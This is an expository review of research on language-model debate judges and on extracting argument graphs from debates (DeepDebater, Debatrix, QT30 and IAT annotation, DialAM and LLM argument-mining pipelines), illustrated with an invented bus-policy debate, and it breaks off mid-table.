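DeepDebater, the system in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025), follows the tournament format much more closely. It produces all eight speeches of a policy debate and the cross-examinations between them. Its evidence comes from a keyword search of more than three million cards that school and college debaters have used. For each part of a speech, several copies of a small language model (GPT-4.1 mini) propose an argument, search for evidence and criticise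 the draft until a reviewing copy accepts it or it reaches the revision limit. Each new speech starts from the entire transcript so far.

Another model, the Judge Agent, reads the full transcript and writes a reason for decision, the explanation a human judge gives after a round. Roush and colleagues don't describe a separate flow made from the transcript before the decision, so any tracking of answers happens as the model reads.

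DeepDebater argued 20 simulated rounds with Gemini as the judge. In ten, its 1NC and later speeches faced a human-written 1AC, and it won nine. In the other ten, its 1AC faced a human-written 1NC, and it won eight. It won 85% overall, but with only 20 rounds, that result is consistent with a true win rate of about 62% to 97%.

Roush and colleagues then gave the same 20 transcripts to two other judges. Claude gave the system 80% of the rounds and GPT-4.1 gave it 83%. They also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

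κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of rounds on which two judges agreed, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each voted for the system. Agreement with Gemini was high for both Claude (kappa = 0.75) and GPT-4.1 (kappa = 0.89).

These numbers can't come from one verdict per judge per round. No whole number of wins out of 20 comes to 83%. If Claude gave the system 16 wins and Gemini gave it 17, they could have disagreed on one round, for a kappa of 0.83, or on three, for a kappa of 0.48. Neither matches the reported 0.75. The figures may be averages over repeated runs, but it would be unwise to rely on their exact values.

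Even perfect agreement among the three language models would not show that their decisions were right. They may share a bias, such as one towards a high density of quotations, and a debate has no answer key that would expose it. Elasky and colleagues list several known faults of model judges from earlier work, including a bias towards longer text and text that resembles their own. The 85% shows that Gemini usually chose this system's speeches over the human-written cases it faced. A panel of experienced human judges might have voted differently, and a live opponent could have exploited any arguments the system dropped.

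Five debate coaches rated three of the system's advantages (arguments that the plan would do some good) and three written by people, without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, the system's averaged 4.32 for quality and the human ones 3.65. These ratings are better evidence of persuasive writing than the model verdicts are, but a single advantage read on its own contains no replies.

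The Judge Agent's explanations often praised the system's line-by-line refutation, but this doesn't establish that replies decided the rounds, because a model's explanation is weak evidence of why it reached its verdict. When Prasad and Nguyen's debaters privately wrote down a numerical estimate of their chances, the confidence they then reported did not match it in 9% to 20% of cases, depending on the set-up.

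### Taking notes speech by speech

*Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) has a language model judge a debate from its own notes, partly because a long debate can distract a model or exceed its input limit. The model analyzes one speech at a time, using the speech's full text and the analyses it wrote of all the earlier speeches, but not the earlier speeches themselves. It then decides the debate from the analyses alone. Separate passes cover arguments, sources and language, plus clash in the longest debates, and another step combines their results.

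The analyses are in prose, so unlike a flow they have no rows to align an argument with its answer. But they share a flow's main weakness, which is that they can leave out parts of a speech. In the longest debates, each analysis was about a sixth as long as the speech it described. If the analysis of A2 covered the winter figures but left out the clause about overnight charging, no later step could recover that clause.

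Liang and colleagues tested Debatrix on 22 debates from knockout rounds of university championships in the British Parliamentary format, where four teams compete, two on each side. The model had to name a winning team. Debatrix, running on GPT-3.5, was right 51.5% of the time, while GPT-4, a stronger model, was right 34.9% of the time when it read the whole transcript at once.

This result seems to be weaker evidence for taking notes than it first appears, because the baselines are unusually high. Two teams advanced in 16 of the 22 debates, and Liang and colleagues counted either as correct, so a random guess would be right 43% of the time. The opening opposition team was among the winners in 16 debates, so always naming it would have scored 73%.

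GPT-4 did worse than chance because it favored teams that spoke late. Over three runs it gave 66 verdicts, all for one of the two closing teams, which speak in the second half, and 56 of them for the team that speaks last. Liang and colleagues conjecture that when the teams are similarly strong, the model prefers the one that can refute the others without being refuted. If so, GPT-4 tracked which arguments went unanswered but not whether anyone had a chance to answer them, which tournament judges do take into account. It did better on a set of debates in which the first speaker also spoke last.

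It is also doubtful that the notes improved the model's judgment of long debates. One variant did the same kind of analysis but read the full text of earlier speeches each time. It scored only 36.4%, but it failed to finish a third of the verdicts because the text exceeded its input limit. Of the 44 verdicts it finished, 24 (55%) were right, slightly above Debatrix's score. The finished debates were presumably the shorter ones, so the comparison isn't quite fair to Debatrix.

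On 100 shorter written debates from the website DebateArt, Debatrix did beat this variant, with a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.440, where naming the wrong winner counts as an error of 1 and a mistaken tie as 0.5. When the models had to predict only who had argued better, leaving aside sources and language, Debatrix's error was about 0.475, compared with 0.472 for calling every debate a tie.

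These debates are about 15,000 tokens each, which GPT-4 could read whole. Current models can take in far more, so input limits are no longer a reason for the design. A record of the debate may still be useful to a person. *Conch* (2025), a visualisation system for competitive debates, uses a language model to pick out clash points, viewpoints and strategies from a transcript, and draws how the clash points develop over the round. The human analyst does the judging and can go back to the text when the picture looks wrong.

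### Do model judges use the replies?

If replies don't affect the verdict, there is little point in tracking them. In the most direct test of whether they do, Elasky and colleagues removed speeches from the debates in their programming and logic experiments and gave the shortened versions to the same judges.

In the full format, the proposer and the critic spoke in two rounds, neither seeing the other's speech for that round before giving their own. The judge then decided whether the proposed solution was correct. In a shorter version, the judge saw only the proposed solution and the critic's opening. Elasky and colleagues scored the verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for spotting correct solutions and the F1 for spotting incorrect ones. The table shows the scores on 976 programming problems, with the same 122-billion-parameter model playing both debaters.

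| What the judge saw | Smaller judge (35 billion) | Judge as large as the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and the proposer's defence of it | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Whole debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The critic's opening raised the smaller judge's score by 0.185, and the later speeches added nothing. In the three pairings of debater and judge where debate helped, the verdicts with and without the later speeches were the same in 94% to 99% of cases. A critic's opening is itself a reply to the proposer, so judges did use one reply, but they didn't use the answer to it. In the bus debate, this would be like a judge who benefits from hearing N1 and N2 but votes the same way whether or not she hears A2.

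The design gave the later speeches little chance to affect the judge's decision. The critic chose its position before any speeches and couldn't change it. When it agreed with the proposer, they had nothing to argue about. When the critic objected to a piece of code, the judge could test the objection by working through the critic's example, without the proposer's reply.

Later speeches sometimes made the judge's verdict worse. Elasky and colleagues looked at rounds where both debaters called the solution correct and the judge agreed after the openings but changed its mind by the end. The judge tended to invent its own counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and overrule both debaters. The researchers traced this partly to the prompt, which told the judge to distrust the proposer and work through an example itself. A simpler prompt without those instructions raised the smaller judge's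 score from 0.692 to 0.774 when it heard only the proposer, but hardly changed its score on debates.

An older study supports the same conclusion. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate copies of themselves about long reading passages. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. But they were only slightly more accurate with debate than when two advocates argued for opposite answers without refuting each other, so most of the benefit apparently came from seeing a case for each side.

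Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges improved, but the models' results were mixed even when nobody had planted a belief in them beforehand. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

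Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models had little to gain because they already had most of the facts, while about half of the people started with a false belief about the topic. This makes it hard to conclude that people read debates better than the models do. The experiment also compared a whole debate with a single advocate, so it can't separate the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of hearing them answer each other.

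### Whether a record of replies would help

These results could mean that tracking replies does little to help a model judge, because a capable judge decides after checking the first good objection. In the pairings where debate helped Elasky and colleagues' judges, the judge scored within three points of the critic's own score at classifying solutions. If those judges were in effect adopting the critic's view, they didn't need to know who answered whom.

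Or the replies may have made no difference because model judges are bad at following them, in which case an explicit record of answered and dropped arguments would make up for that weakness. GPT-4's preference for the last speaker fits this explanation, as does the result mentioned earlier in which a deliberately weakened judge benefited from an extra rebuttal turn during training.

The weak judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, however, seem to have had a different problem. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed when it heard only the proposer. That figure was 16% after the critic's opening and 31% after the full debate. The later speeches apparently got the judge to check more often, but its accuracy didn't improve. Since the critic was no better than the judge in these pairings, a record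 showing that the critic's objection went unanswered would make a judge like this more confident in an objection that might well be wrong.

Results from existing prompts also don't establish whether tracking answered and dropped arguments improves judging. Prasad and Nguyen's judges had to list every clash and drop and still disagreed in most debates, but no comparison group judged the same debates without the list. Elasky and colleagues' experiments with a simpler prompt suggest that detailed instructions can make a judge worse.

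The case for tracking is probably strongest when the judge can't check the objection and the answer contains a new fact. N2 is the objection that the depot's connection is too weak. The judge can't test this by working through an example, and only the reply contains the relevant fact, that the buses charge overnight within the power the depot already draws. Code and logic puzzles seldom work like this, because the judge is given the whole problem.

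A fair test would use questions of this kind with known answers and give the same judge the same transcripts with and without an accurate list of who answered what. A third group of judges should get a list with a few answers missing, since programs and debaters making such lists will sometimes omit a clause like the one in A2.

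## Argument graphs of televised debates, made by annotators and by programs

A list of who answered what can help a judge only if it is accurate, and an accurate list is hard to make from live speech. Researchers who study broadcast politics have done something similar by hand, drawing argument graphs from transcripts under detailed rules. Other researchers use these graphs to train and test programs.

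### The QT30 corpus

*Question Time* is a weekly BBC programme in which members of the public put questions to a panel of politicians and other public figures. *QT30* (Hautli-Janisz, Kikteva and colleagues, 2022) describes a corpus of 30 episodes from 2020 and 2021. The corpus covers more than 29 hours of television and about 280,000 words, spoken by one moderator, 125 panel members and over 300 audience members. When it came out, it was the largest collection of analysed argument in dialogue.

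The team gave more than 60 students a 15-hour course and kept the best 38 as annotators. They cut each transcript, usually about 10,000 words, into excerpts of 150 to 250 words. One annotator drew each excerpt's graph, and a second, picked at random, reviewed it and discussed the choices with the first. In a separate pass, annotators added links between excerpts, for example where a speaker returned to an earlier point. Over 90% of connections are within a single excerpt.

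The finished corpus has 5,205 support links, 976 attacks and 4,637 links that mark one statement as a rephrasing of another. Only 340 of the attacks, about 11 per episode, target another speaker's claim. A debate judge would care most about these links, but they make up about 3% of the total. *Question Time* isn't a contest, and the panellists spend most of their time answering the audience and defending their own claims.

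### What an annotator records

The annotators followed Inference Anchoring Theory (IAT), a scheme that ties every link between claims to the moment in the conversation that produced it. *Recognising Argumentation In Dialogical Context* (2014) illustrates the need for this with a three-line exchange. Bob says we should increase funding for science, Alice asks why, and Bob replies that science is necessary for successful industry. Bob never says "because", so a program that looks for words like that would find no argument. His second statement is a reason for his first because Alice had just asked for one.

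The right side of an IAT diagram holds the locutions, which are the words as each person spoke them, with the speaker's name and usually the time. Arrows called transitions join a locution to a later one that responds to it. *A Quick Start Guide to Inference Anchoring Theory (IAT)* (2023), from the University of Dundee's Centre for Argument Technology, compares transitions to moves in chess. An answer to a question follows a rule of conversation, as castling follows a rule of chess, but a sudden change of subject follows no such rule and gets no transition.

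The left side holds the propositions, which are full sentences that express what the locutions claimed. Three relations can join them:

- Inference: one proposition gives a reason to accept another. This is the support link of an ordinary argument graph.
- Conflict: one proposition offers an incompatible alternative to another. This is the attack link. Annotators test for it by asking whether a person could hold both propositions without being incoherent.
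- Rephrase: one proposition restates or refines another. Answers to questions also count as rephrases, because they fill in what the question left open.

Illocutionary connections link the two sides and record what the speaker was doing. "Asserting" links a locution to its proposition. "Arguing" links a transition to an inference, "disagreeing" links one to a conflict, and "restating" links one to a rephrase. An annotator who draws an attack between two claims must therefore also identify the exchange in which somebody made it. In Bob and Alice's case, the inference is connected to the transition from "Why?" to Bob's reply.

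Under the guide, annotators must record the arguments that speakers intended, including bad ones, and leave out connections that the speakers did not intend, even if the annotators can see them. The method of Misra and colleagues scores every pair of arguments, so it can include connections that no speaker intended.

### The work before the first link

Before drawing the graph, an annotator splits the speech into units, each with its own role in the argument. The annotator removes the "So" from "So, bananas are yellow" because the link between units in the graph will show that meaning. The annotator also leaves out remarks that only manage the conversation, such as a moderator's "Paul." when she calls on a panellist. "I think that A" usually becomes "A". This makes graphs easier to draw, but it makes a hesitant claim look the same as a confident one, and a judge might want to know the difference.

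The annotator then rewrites each unit so that a stranger could understand it on its own. The edits replace pronouns other than "we" with the things they refer to and restore words the speaker left out, while changing as little as possible.

Reported speech usually becomes two units, the whole report and the thing reported. Without this step, a debater who begins "They say the depot can cope" would seem to claim it herself. The results can be confusing, as when the journalist Mehdi Hasan said in a QT30 debate that official guidance had until recently allowed Afghans to be returned to Kabul on the grounds that it was safe, "which I find absurd". The annotators split the sentence in two and marked the second part as an attack on the first. Hasan is therefore recorded as disagreeing with himself, though he was disagreeing with the Home Office. This is one of 636 such self-attacks, which make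 up almost two-thirds of the conflicts in QT30, so anyone using the graphs to find clashes between speakers should be careful with the raw totals.

Annotators must decide what the speaker intended by each question. If a debater asks "Can the depot charge the fleet?" because she wants to know, the proposition is that the depot can or cannot charge the fleet. If she means it rhetorically, the proposition is that the depot can't. An assertive question, such as "Isn't the connection too weak?", both states an opinion and asks for a reply. QT30 contains 2,353 questions, and its annotators linked only 899 to an answer. Some of the rest were rhetorical and needed no answer, but half of all the questions were pure requests for information or opinion, so panellists must have left many of those unanswered.

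### The bus debate under these rules

N2, A2 and N3 from the bus debate divide into seven units. The middle column below has the words as spoken, and the right column has one reasonable reconstruction.

| Unit | Locution | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| N2a | The depot's grid connection cannot charge the fleet | The depot's grid connection cannot charge the fleet of electric buses. |
| N2b | a new one would wipe out the saving | A new grid connection would wipe out the saving from electric buses. |
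| A2a | The winter figures come from an older model | The winter range figures come from an older model of electric bus. |
| A2b | the new one keeps its range | The new model of electric bus keeps its range in winter. |
| A2c | it charges overnight | The new model of electric bus charges overnight. |
| A2d | it stays within the power the depot already draws | The new model of electric bus stays within the power the depot already draws. |
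| N3 | They never answered us on the grid | The affirmative side never answered us on whether the grid connection can charge the fleet. |

The two halves of N2 count against the affirmative's claim about cost (A1) only together, because the objection fails if the old connection is strong enough or a new one is cheap. But a conflict in IAT can have only one source. The Centre for Argument Technology recommends either treating such a pair as one unit or adding the conclusion that the speaker left unsaid, here that electric buses don't cost less over their lifetime. With the second option, the annotator draws a joint inference from N2a and N2b to that conclusion, and a conflict from the conclusion to A1. This shows more, because a reader can see that the affirmative disputes N2a but doesn't respond to N2b.

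In A2, the word "since" makes A2c a reason for A2d, so the annotator draws an inference and anchors it in the transition between them. It is harder to decide whether A2d also conflicts with N2a. If it does, A2d responds to both A2c and N2a. The rules allow a transition from N2a that skips the locutions in between, but the guide discourages drawing two transitions into the same locution. The annotator should therefore draw one transition that starts at both A2c and N2a, and attach both "arguing" and "disagreeing" to it. Only the starting point at N2a, the "disagreeing" and the conflict itself would record the embedded clash.

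Whether to draw the conflict depends partly on what "it" means in A2d. If "it" means the fleet of new buses, the two claims can't both be true. If "it" means a single bus, they can, because one bus could stay within the depot's power even if the whole fleet doesn't. The annotator also has to decide whether the speaker meant the clause as a reply, the question that divided the two imaginary tournament judges. The drawing software that the QT30 team used can't mark a link as doubtful, so annotators choose the reading they find most likely.

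N3 fits the scheme badly. It does not conflict with A2d, because a person could believe both that the new buses stay within the depot's power and that the affirmative never said so in reply. Yet a unit counts as argumentative only if it is related to another proposition. If the annotator leaves N3 out, as in the earlier graph of this debate, the graph omits the accusation that may decide the round. If she draws it as support for N2a, the graph contains an inference from a remark that may be false.

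IAT has no symbol for an unanswered argument either. If nobody answers N2a, the only sign in the graph is that no conflict points at it, much as the only sign of a dropped argument in a flow is an empty cell. A reader can't tell whether the other side dropped the argument or the annotator missed the answer.

### When two annotators draw the same excerpt

To measure agreement between annotators, the QT30 team had a second annotator draw new argument graphs from scratch for a sample of excerpts from every episode. The team compared the graphs using the Combined Argument Similarity Score (CASS), which averages separate scores for how the annotators split the text, which argument links they drew and what they thought the speakers were doing. The score was 0.56, which the team calls moderate. An earlier corpus of US presidential debates had reached 0.752. The QT30 team attributes its lower score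 to the number of annotators and their varied experience.

In *Disagreement space in argument analysis* (Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed, 2022), a senior analyst classified every difference between two independent graphs of each of 67 excerpts. The analyst found 1,402 differences, or about 21 per excerpt, although the average graph had about 14 propositions.

| Category | What it covers | Number | Share |
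|---|---|---|---|
| Error | One annotator broke a written rule | 907 | 65% |
| Fuzziness | The language is vague and allows slightly different analyses | 288 | 20% |
| Ambiguity | The words support two distinct analyses | 207 | 15% |

The largest group of errors, 355, concerned links. Some links pointed the wrong way, and annotators often marked a response as an answer when the panellist had avoided the question. The second mistake is worse than most for a debate judge, because it credits a side with a reply it never gave.

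Another 258 errors came from rewriting. In one case, two annotators rewrote the remark "It is deep hypocrisy" in ways that would attract different objections. One took it to be about the politician Robert Buckland, and the other took it to be about letting footballers and VIPs into the country without quarantine during lockdown. The analyst ruled that only the second reading fitted the context.

When a speaker is ambiguous, annotators can disagree without either being wrong. In an exchange about Covid, the politician Andy Burnham mentioned high case numbers, agreed that they weren't turning into hospital admissions, and ended "So creeping up." One annotator filled in the missing subject as deaths and the other as cases, and the analyst accepted both. Better training can't resolve this kind of ambiguity, though a follow-up question to Burnham might have.

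Another annotator had already reviewed all of these graphs as part of the normal process, so nearly seven rule violations per graph had survived that review. The classification rests mainly on one analyst's judgment, and a different analyst might have called some of the errors fuzzy. Still, the study is a reason to distrust any single graph of a debate, including a carefully made one.

### What programs recover from the same debates

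DialAM, a 2024 shared task (an open competition between programs), used excerpts from QT30 that annotators had already split and rewritten, with the transitions in place. The programs had to add the relations between propositions and the illocutionary connections. A program would get A2d, for example, as a finished sentence about the new model of bus, and would know which turn responded to which. This is a fair way to study how programs draw links, but the scores don't measure how well a program would handle an ordinary transcript.

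In *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026) started from the transcript instead. They simplified the QT30 graphs to supports and attacks, leaving out rephrases, and dropped excerpts with very little argument. Their programs had to find the units in the text and then link them. Some were older neural networks trained on 669 excerpts. Others were openly available language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, given only instructions and up to five worked examples. The test set had 168 other excerpts.

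A predicted unit counted as correct if it overlapped a unit in the reference graph by at least half. A predicted link counted if both of its units were correct, the reference graph linked the same pair, and the label (support or attack) matched. A Qwen2.5 model that produced the whole graph in one step had the highest precision on links, 0.44, with a recall of 0.22, which gives an F1 of about 0.29. It found one or two of the six links in an average excerpt, and more than half of the links it drew were wrong. The trained networks did much worse, with a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 0.06 when one network found the units and another linked them.

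The models were much better at labelling links than at finding them. When a program paired the right two units, it nearly always recognised a support and usually recognised an attack. Most of the errors came earlier. The models tended to split the text into too many pieces, so the ends of a link no longer matched the reference. They also predicted few links. In the two other collections that the researchers tested, where related statements are often further apart, the models mostly linked neighbouring statements. In one Reddit discussion, a model had to connect "You are wrong" to "he's killing it", a link that makes sense only with the surrounding turns.

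Such a program would probably miss the reply to N2. A2d comes five units after N2a, doesn't mention the grid, and directly follows A2c, a clause it obviously belongs with. A program that joins neighbours would link A2d only to A2c.

The same Qwen model also did worse on a different kind of conversation, with a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 0.08 on transcripts of a game in which people solve a mystery together. A formal debate differs from *Question Time* at least as much as that game does, with longer speeches and replies that may come several minutes after the argument they answer. The language models in this comparison are small and came out in 2024 and early 2025. Larger ones can surely do better, but it is unclear by how much.

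### How high a score could go

A program's score depends on the quality of the reference graph as well as on the program. Suppose two annotators each decide correctly 80% of the time whether a given pair of units is linked, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. A program that made no mistakes would match either annotator only 80% of the time, and could score higher only by repeating the annotator's mistakes.

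The limit is therefore the reliability of the reference, which is different from the agreement between annotators. A very good program can agree with each of two people more often than they agree with each other. The 0.56 for human agreement in QT30 and the 0.29 for links measure different things, so they don't show that programs are halfway to human performance. The 0.56 is a CASS score, which also gives credit for splitting the text and recognising what the speakers were doing, while the 0.29 is an F1 score for links alone. A fair comparison would score the second annotator's graph by the same rule that Bhargava and colleagues applied to their models.

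Stricter checking would improve the reference and could remove some of this limit, because most of the disagreements that the senior analyst found were violations of written rules. For the ambiguous cases, researchers could keep both graphs and accept a match with either. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues published their double annotations partly so that others can test programs against more than one answer.

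Even if the reference annotations were perfect, a program could miss all 340 attacks between speakers in QT30 and still find about 97% of the links. That program would be useless to a judge, so researchers who want to help judges should report recall on those attacks separately, and perhaps also on the ones that come more than a few sentences after their target.

### Checking a link against the words

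Both people and programs get links wrong, so readers need a way to compare the graph with what the speakers said. *DEBARGVIS* (Gruber, Kikteva and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive display that puts the QT30 graph on a timeline running from left to right. Each speaker has a row, except that all audience members share one. Each unit of speech is a thin bar, and coloured arrows between the bars show arguing (green), disagreeing (red), restating (purple) and answering (orange).

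The transcript and a video of the programme appear beside the timeline. Dragging a slider enlarges a stretch of the timeline and moves the transcript and video to the same moment. Pointing at a bar underlines its words in the transcript and highlights the words it supports, attacks or rephrases in the colour of the link. If those words lie outside the selected stretch, they appear over the timeline. In the bus debate, a reader who doubted the red arrow from A2d to N2a could quickly read both sentences together, then play the clip to hear whether the speaker sounded as if she was replying.

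The timeline also shows when each argument was made, which a plain graph doesn't. In an episode from November 2021, Gruber and colleagues could see the four audience questions as four nearly separate blocks of arrows. Most exchanges between speakers were between the panel and either the moderator or the public, and the panellists seldom engaged with each other. The tool's designers demonstrated it on one episode, which doesn't establish that ordinary viewers would judge a debate better with the tool.

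The display works only with data in the IAT format, although its designers expect that others could adapt it. It also depends entirely on the annotators' links. A reader can easily check the arrows on the screen, but the display doesn't flag missing ones. If the annotator hadn't linked A2d to N2a, a reader who suspected an omission would have to search the rest of the transcript for an answer, as a judge without a graph would.

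## Language models that recover an argument graph from a debate

Annotators need training, a reviewer and a lot of time to draw the argument graph of a text a few hundred words long. A language model can attempt the same graph in seconds, and several research groups have tested how well this works. In some tests the model gets a list of arguments and only has to link them. In others it starts from plain text and has to find the arguments as well.

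### A debate with its links removed

Sanayei and colleagues removed the links from human-made graphs of debates, had language models rank the arguments, and measured how many of the missing links the models recovered. Three of the graphs came from the acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury arguing over a murder verdict. Another 22 came mostly from DebatePedia, a website that collected arguments for and against a motion. The models saw only a numbered list of the arguments in their original order.

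They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B with six prompts. Three prompts asked directly for a ranking of the arguments, with zero, one or three solved examples. The other three used the same numbers of examples but told the model to reason step by step, considering how each argument supported or attacked earlier ones and listing the links before ranking the arguments. Only these step-by-step prompts produced links to score. The table shows the average F1 across models.

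| Debate | Arguments | No example | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Average of the three acts | | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| DebatePedia (19 debates) | 13 on average | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

With at least one example, the models did much better on the short third act than on the longer ones. GPT-4o, given three examples, recovered 9 of the 10 links in act 3 but only 15 of the 38 in act 1.

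Command R+ did poorly with one example, which distorts the averages. It gave no usable list of links for the play, so the 0.59 covers only the other three models. Those three also average 0.59 with three examples, so the extra examples didn't help them on the play. On DebatePedia, Command R+ rose from 0.09 with one example to 0.72 with three, while the average of the others rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. One example was apparently enough for any model that could follow the format.

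As in the DialAM competition, people had already separated the arguments, so the models only had to link them. Each argument also had at most one target. In a DebatePedia debate about random breath tests that Sanayei and colleagues print in full, every later argument addresses either the opening claim or the argument just before it, so a program could guess many of those targets without understanding the arguments.

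The models seem to have relied on the order of the arguments. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing the links, Llama 3's rankings generally got worse. With the three-example step-by-step prompt, the correlation with the ranking computed from the graph fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. They didn't report how shuffling affected link recovery.

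Relying on the order of statements makes sense in conversation, where people mostly answer what someone has just said, but in policy debate the sentence before an answer is usually part of the same speaker's previous answer.

### Building the graph in stages

Pirozelli and colleagues start from plain text and split the work into stages, some of them optional. Each stage has its own instructions for a language model (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini).

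1. Components: the model lists the claims and premises in the text and leaves out everything else.
2. Selection (optional): it merges components that repeat each other or form one chain of reasoning, then rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone.
3. Conclusion: it picks the main conclusion from the list.
4. Relations: it works outward from the conclusion, naming what supports or attacks each component it reaches. It sees the full text every time.
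5. Leftovers (optional): it looks for a place in the graph for any component still unattached.
6. Refinement (optional): it marks premises that work only together, adds unstated premises, and checks each attack to see whether it is an undercut. The program redirects an undercut to the inference itself.
7. Tidying (optional): the program removes direct links that duplicate a longer path and draws the diagram.

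The fourth stage suits embedded clash because, when the program reaches N2 (the objection about the depot's grid connection), it prompts the model specifically for whatever supports or attacks N2. A model that had missed the clause about overnight charging might detect it then. But the merging stage could already have joined that clause to the rest of A2, since the whole sentence describes the new bus.

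Some of the rules seem to assume that a text has one author. For example, the program merges two leftover components if each counts as a premise of the other. Two debaters who contradict each other can easily produce such a pair, and merging their claims would erase the disagreement.

Pirozelli and colleagues first tested the program on 42 short arguments from a textbook on argumentation, averaging 332 characters each. It found the textbook's components with an F1 of 0.76 and the right main conclusion 92.5% of the time. About 81% of its links were correct, though the evaluator left out arguments where fewer than two components matched the textbook's. Two evaluators gave the refinements average ratings of 2.85 to 2.90 on a three-point scale, but only eight of the arguments contained an undercut.

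The program did much worse on two standard collections, one of clinical trial abstracts and one of student essays. The table gives the F1 for finding which components are linked, ignoring the type of link. The last column shows a 2022 system trained on annotated texts.

| Texts | Program finds the components itself | Program gets the correct components | Trained system finds the components itself |
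|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial abstracts | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Student essays | 0.004 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

The scores in the first column are low partly because a component counted only if it matched the annotators' wording exactly. When 80% similarity was enough, the F1 for components was above 0.60 on both collections. Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that their program understands the arguments and that its errors come mainly from dividing the text in different places than the annotators did.

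This explanation fits the abstracts but not the essays. On the essays, the program scored only 0.23 even with the correct components, less than half the score of the trained system, which had to find the components itself. Length may again be the problem, since the essays are much longer than the abstracts. The program scored higher on the abstracts, 0.52 against 0.40, but the comparison isn't fair because the program received the components and the competing system didn't.

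The graphs also varied considerably between runs. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several and choosing the most coherent, though the most coherent graph of a muddled debate may not be the most accurate.

### A graph that a user can query

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) connects argument extraction to formal reasoning. Users can ask, for example, for the text of every climate argument that a left-wing party made and a right-wing party attacked.

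The work has four steps:

- Tagging: a specially trained model marks where each argument in the debate begins and ends.
- Entities: another model lists the people, parties and topics, and records who made each argument.
- Graph: a model gives each argument an initial strength, then compares it with every earlier argument and estimates the probabilities that it attacks, supports or has nothing to do with it.
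- Reasoning: the system adjusts the strengths according to the attacks and supports, then combines the graph with general rules that the user writes in a description logic, a formal language for stating facts and rules. One rule might be that no party is both left-wing and right-wing. The system can then check the facts against the rules and answer queries.

To decide whether to record an attack, for example, the system subtracts the probabilities of the other two options from the probability of an attack. If the result is above a threshold, the system records the attack as a link with that strength. The three probabilities add up to 1, so a relation with probability *p* has strength *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. The experiments set the threshold at 0, so any relation with a probability above one half becomes a link. A model that is 80% sure that A2 attacks N2 would create a link of strength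 0.6.

Only the tagging has been scored against human annotation, and its model reached an F1 of 0.92 in earlier work. Alfano and colleagues report that the system found about 15 entities per debate, but not how many were correct. They also give formal results for the reasoning, including that the system can answer queries efficiently and without losing answers. These guarantees apply only to the graph the system receives, so a wrong link can still lead to a wrong answer.

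They tested the links on ten debates created for the purpose, averaging 324 words and about ten arguments each. They had no human-made graphs to compare with, so they looked for implausible links, using a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B. With their method, about 7% of attacks were on an argument by the same speaker and 1% of supports were for an argument by another speaker. When they simply asked the model for the links, the figures were 18% and 15%.

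This is a weak test because the input also identifies who made each argument. The model could pass without using the arguments' content, by labelling every pair from the same speaker as support and every pair from different speakers as an attack.

The number of links suggests that something like this may have happened. Across the ten debates the system linked about 80% of all possible pairs, and in the debate that Alfano and colleagues print in detail it linked 17 of 21. A typical graph of ten arguments, with 45 possible pairs, would therefore have about 36 links. The human-made graph for the third act of *Twelve Angry Men* has ten links for 11 arguments. If nearly every argument attacks everything the other side has said, the graph mostly records who was on which side. Such a graph would probably show A2 answering N2, but it might show any other later affirmative argument doing the same.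 A higher threshold would remove some links, but nobody knows whether those would be the incorrect ones.

The query language is also awkward for a debate judge because it can combine conditions with "and" and "or" but not with "not". A judge could search for every negative argument that the affirmative attacked, but to find dropped arguments, which nobody attacked, she would have to compare two lists.

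### Debating each link

Language models sometimes invent a plausible link between two statements that the text doesn't connect. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Jakub Baba and Jarosław Chudziak try to prevent this by having models debate each proposed link.

For each pair of argument components, a model called the manager (Gemini 2.5 Flash) estimates the probability of support, attack and no link. Two debaters, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, are randomly assigned the two most likely labels, and each gets two turns. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then reads the exchange and chooses a label. It is instructed to penalise connections that the text doesn't support and to choose "no link" if neither debater gives sufficient grounds.

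Baba and Chudziak tested this on 80 student essays in which annotators had already marked the argument components. They compared only components in the same paragraph, which gave 2,407 pairs. About two-thirds of the pairs were unlinked, and only 42 were attacks. The table shows macro F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for support, attack and no link.

| Method | Macro F1 | Pairs debated |
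|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain prompt | 0.549 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step-by-step prompt | 0.560 | 0 |
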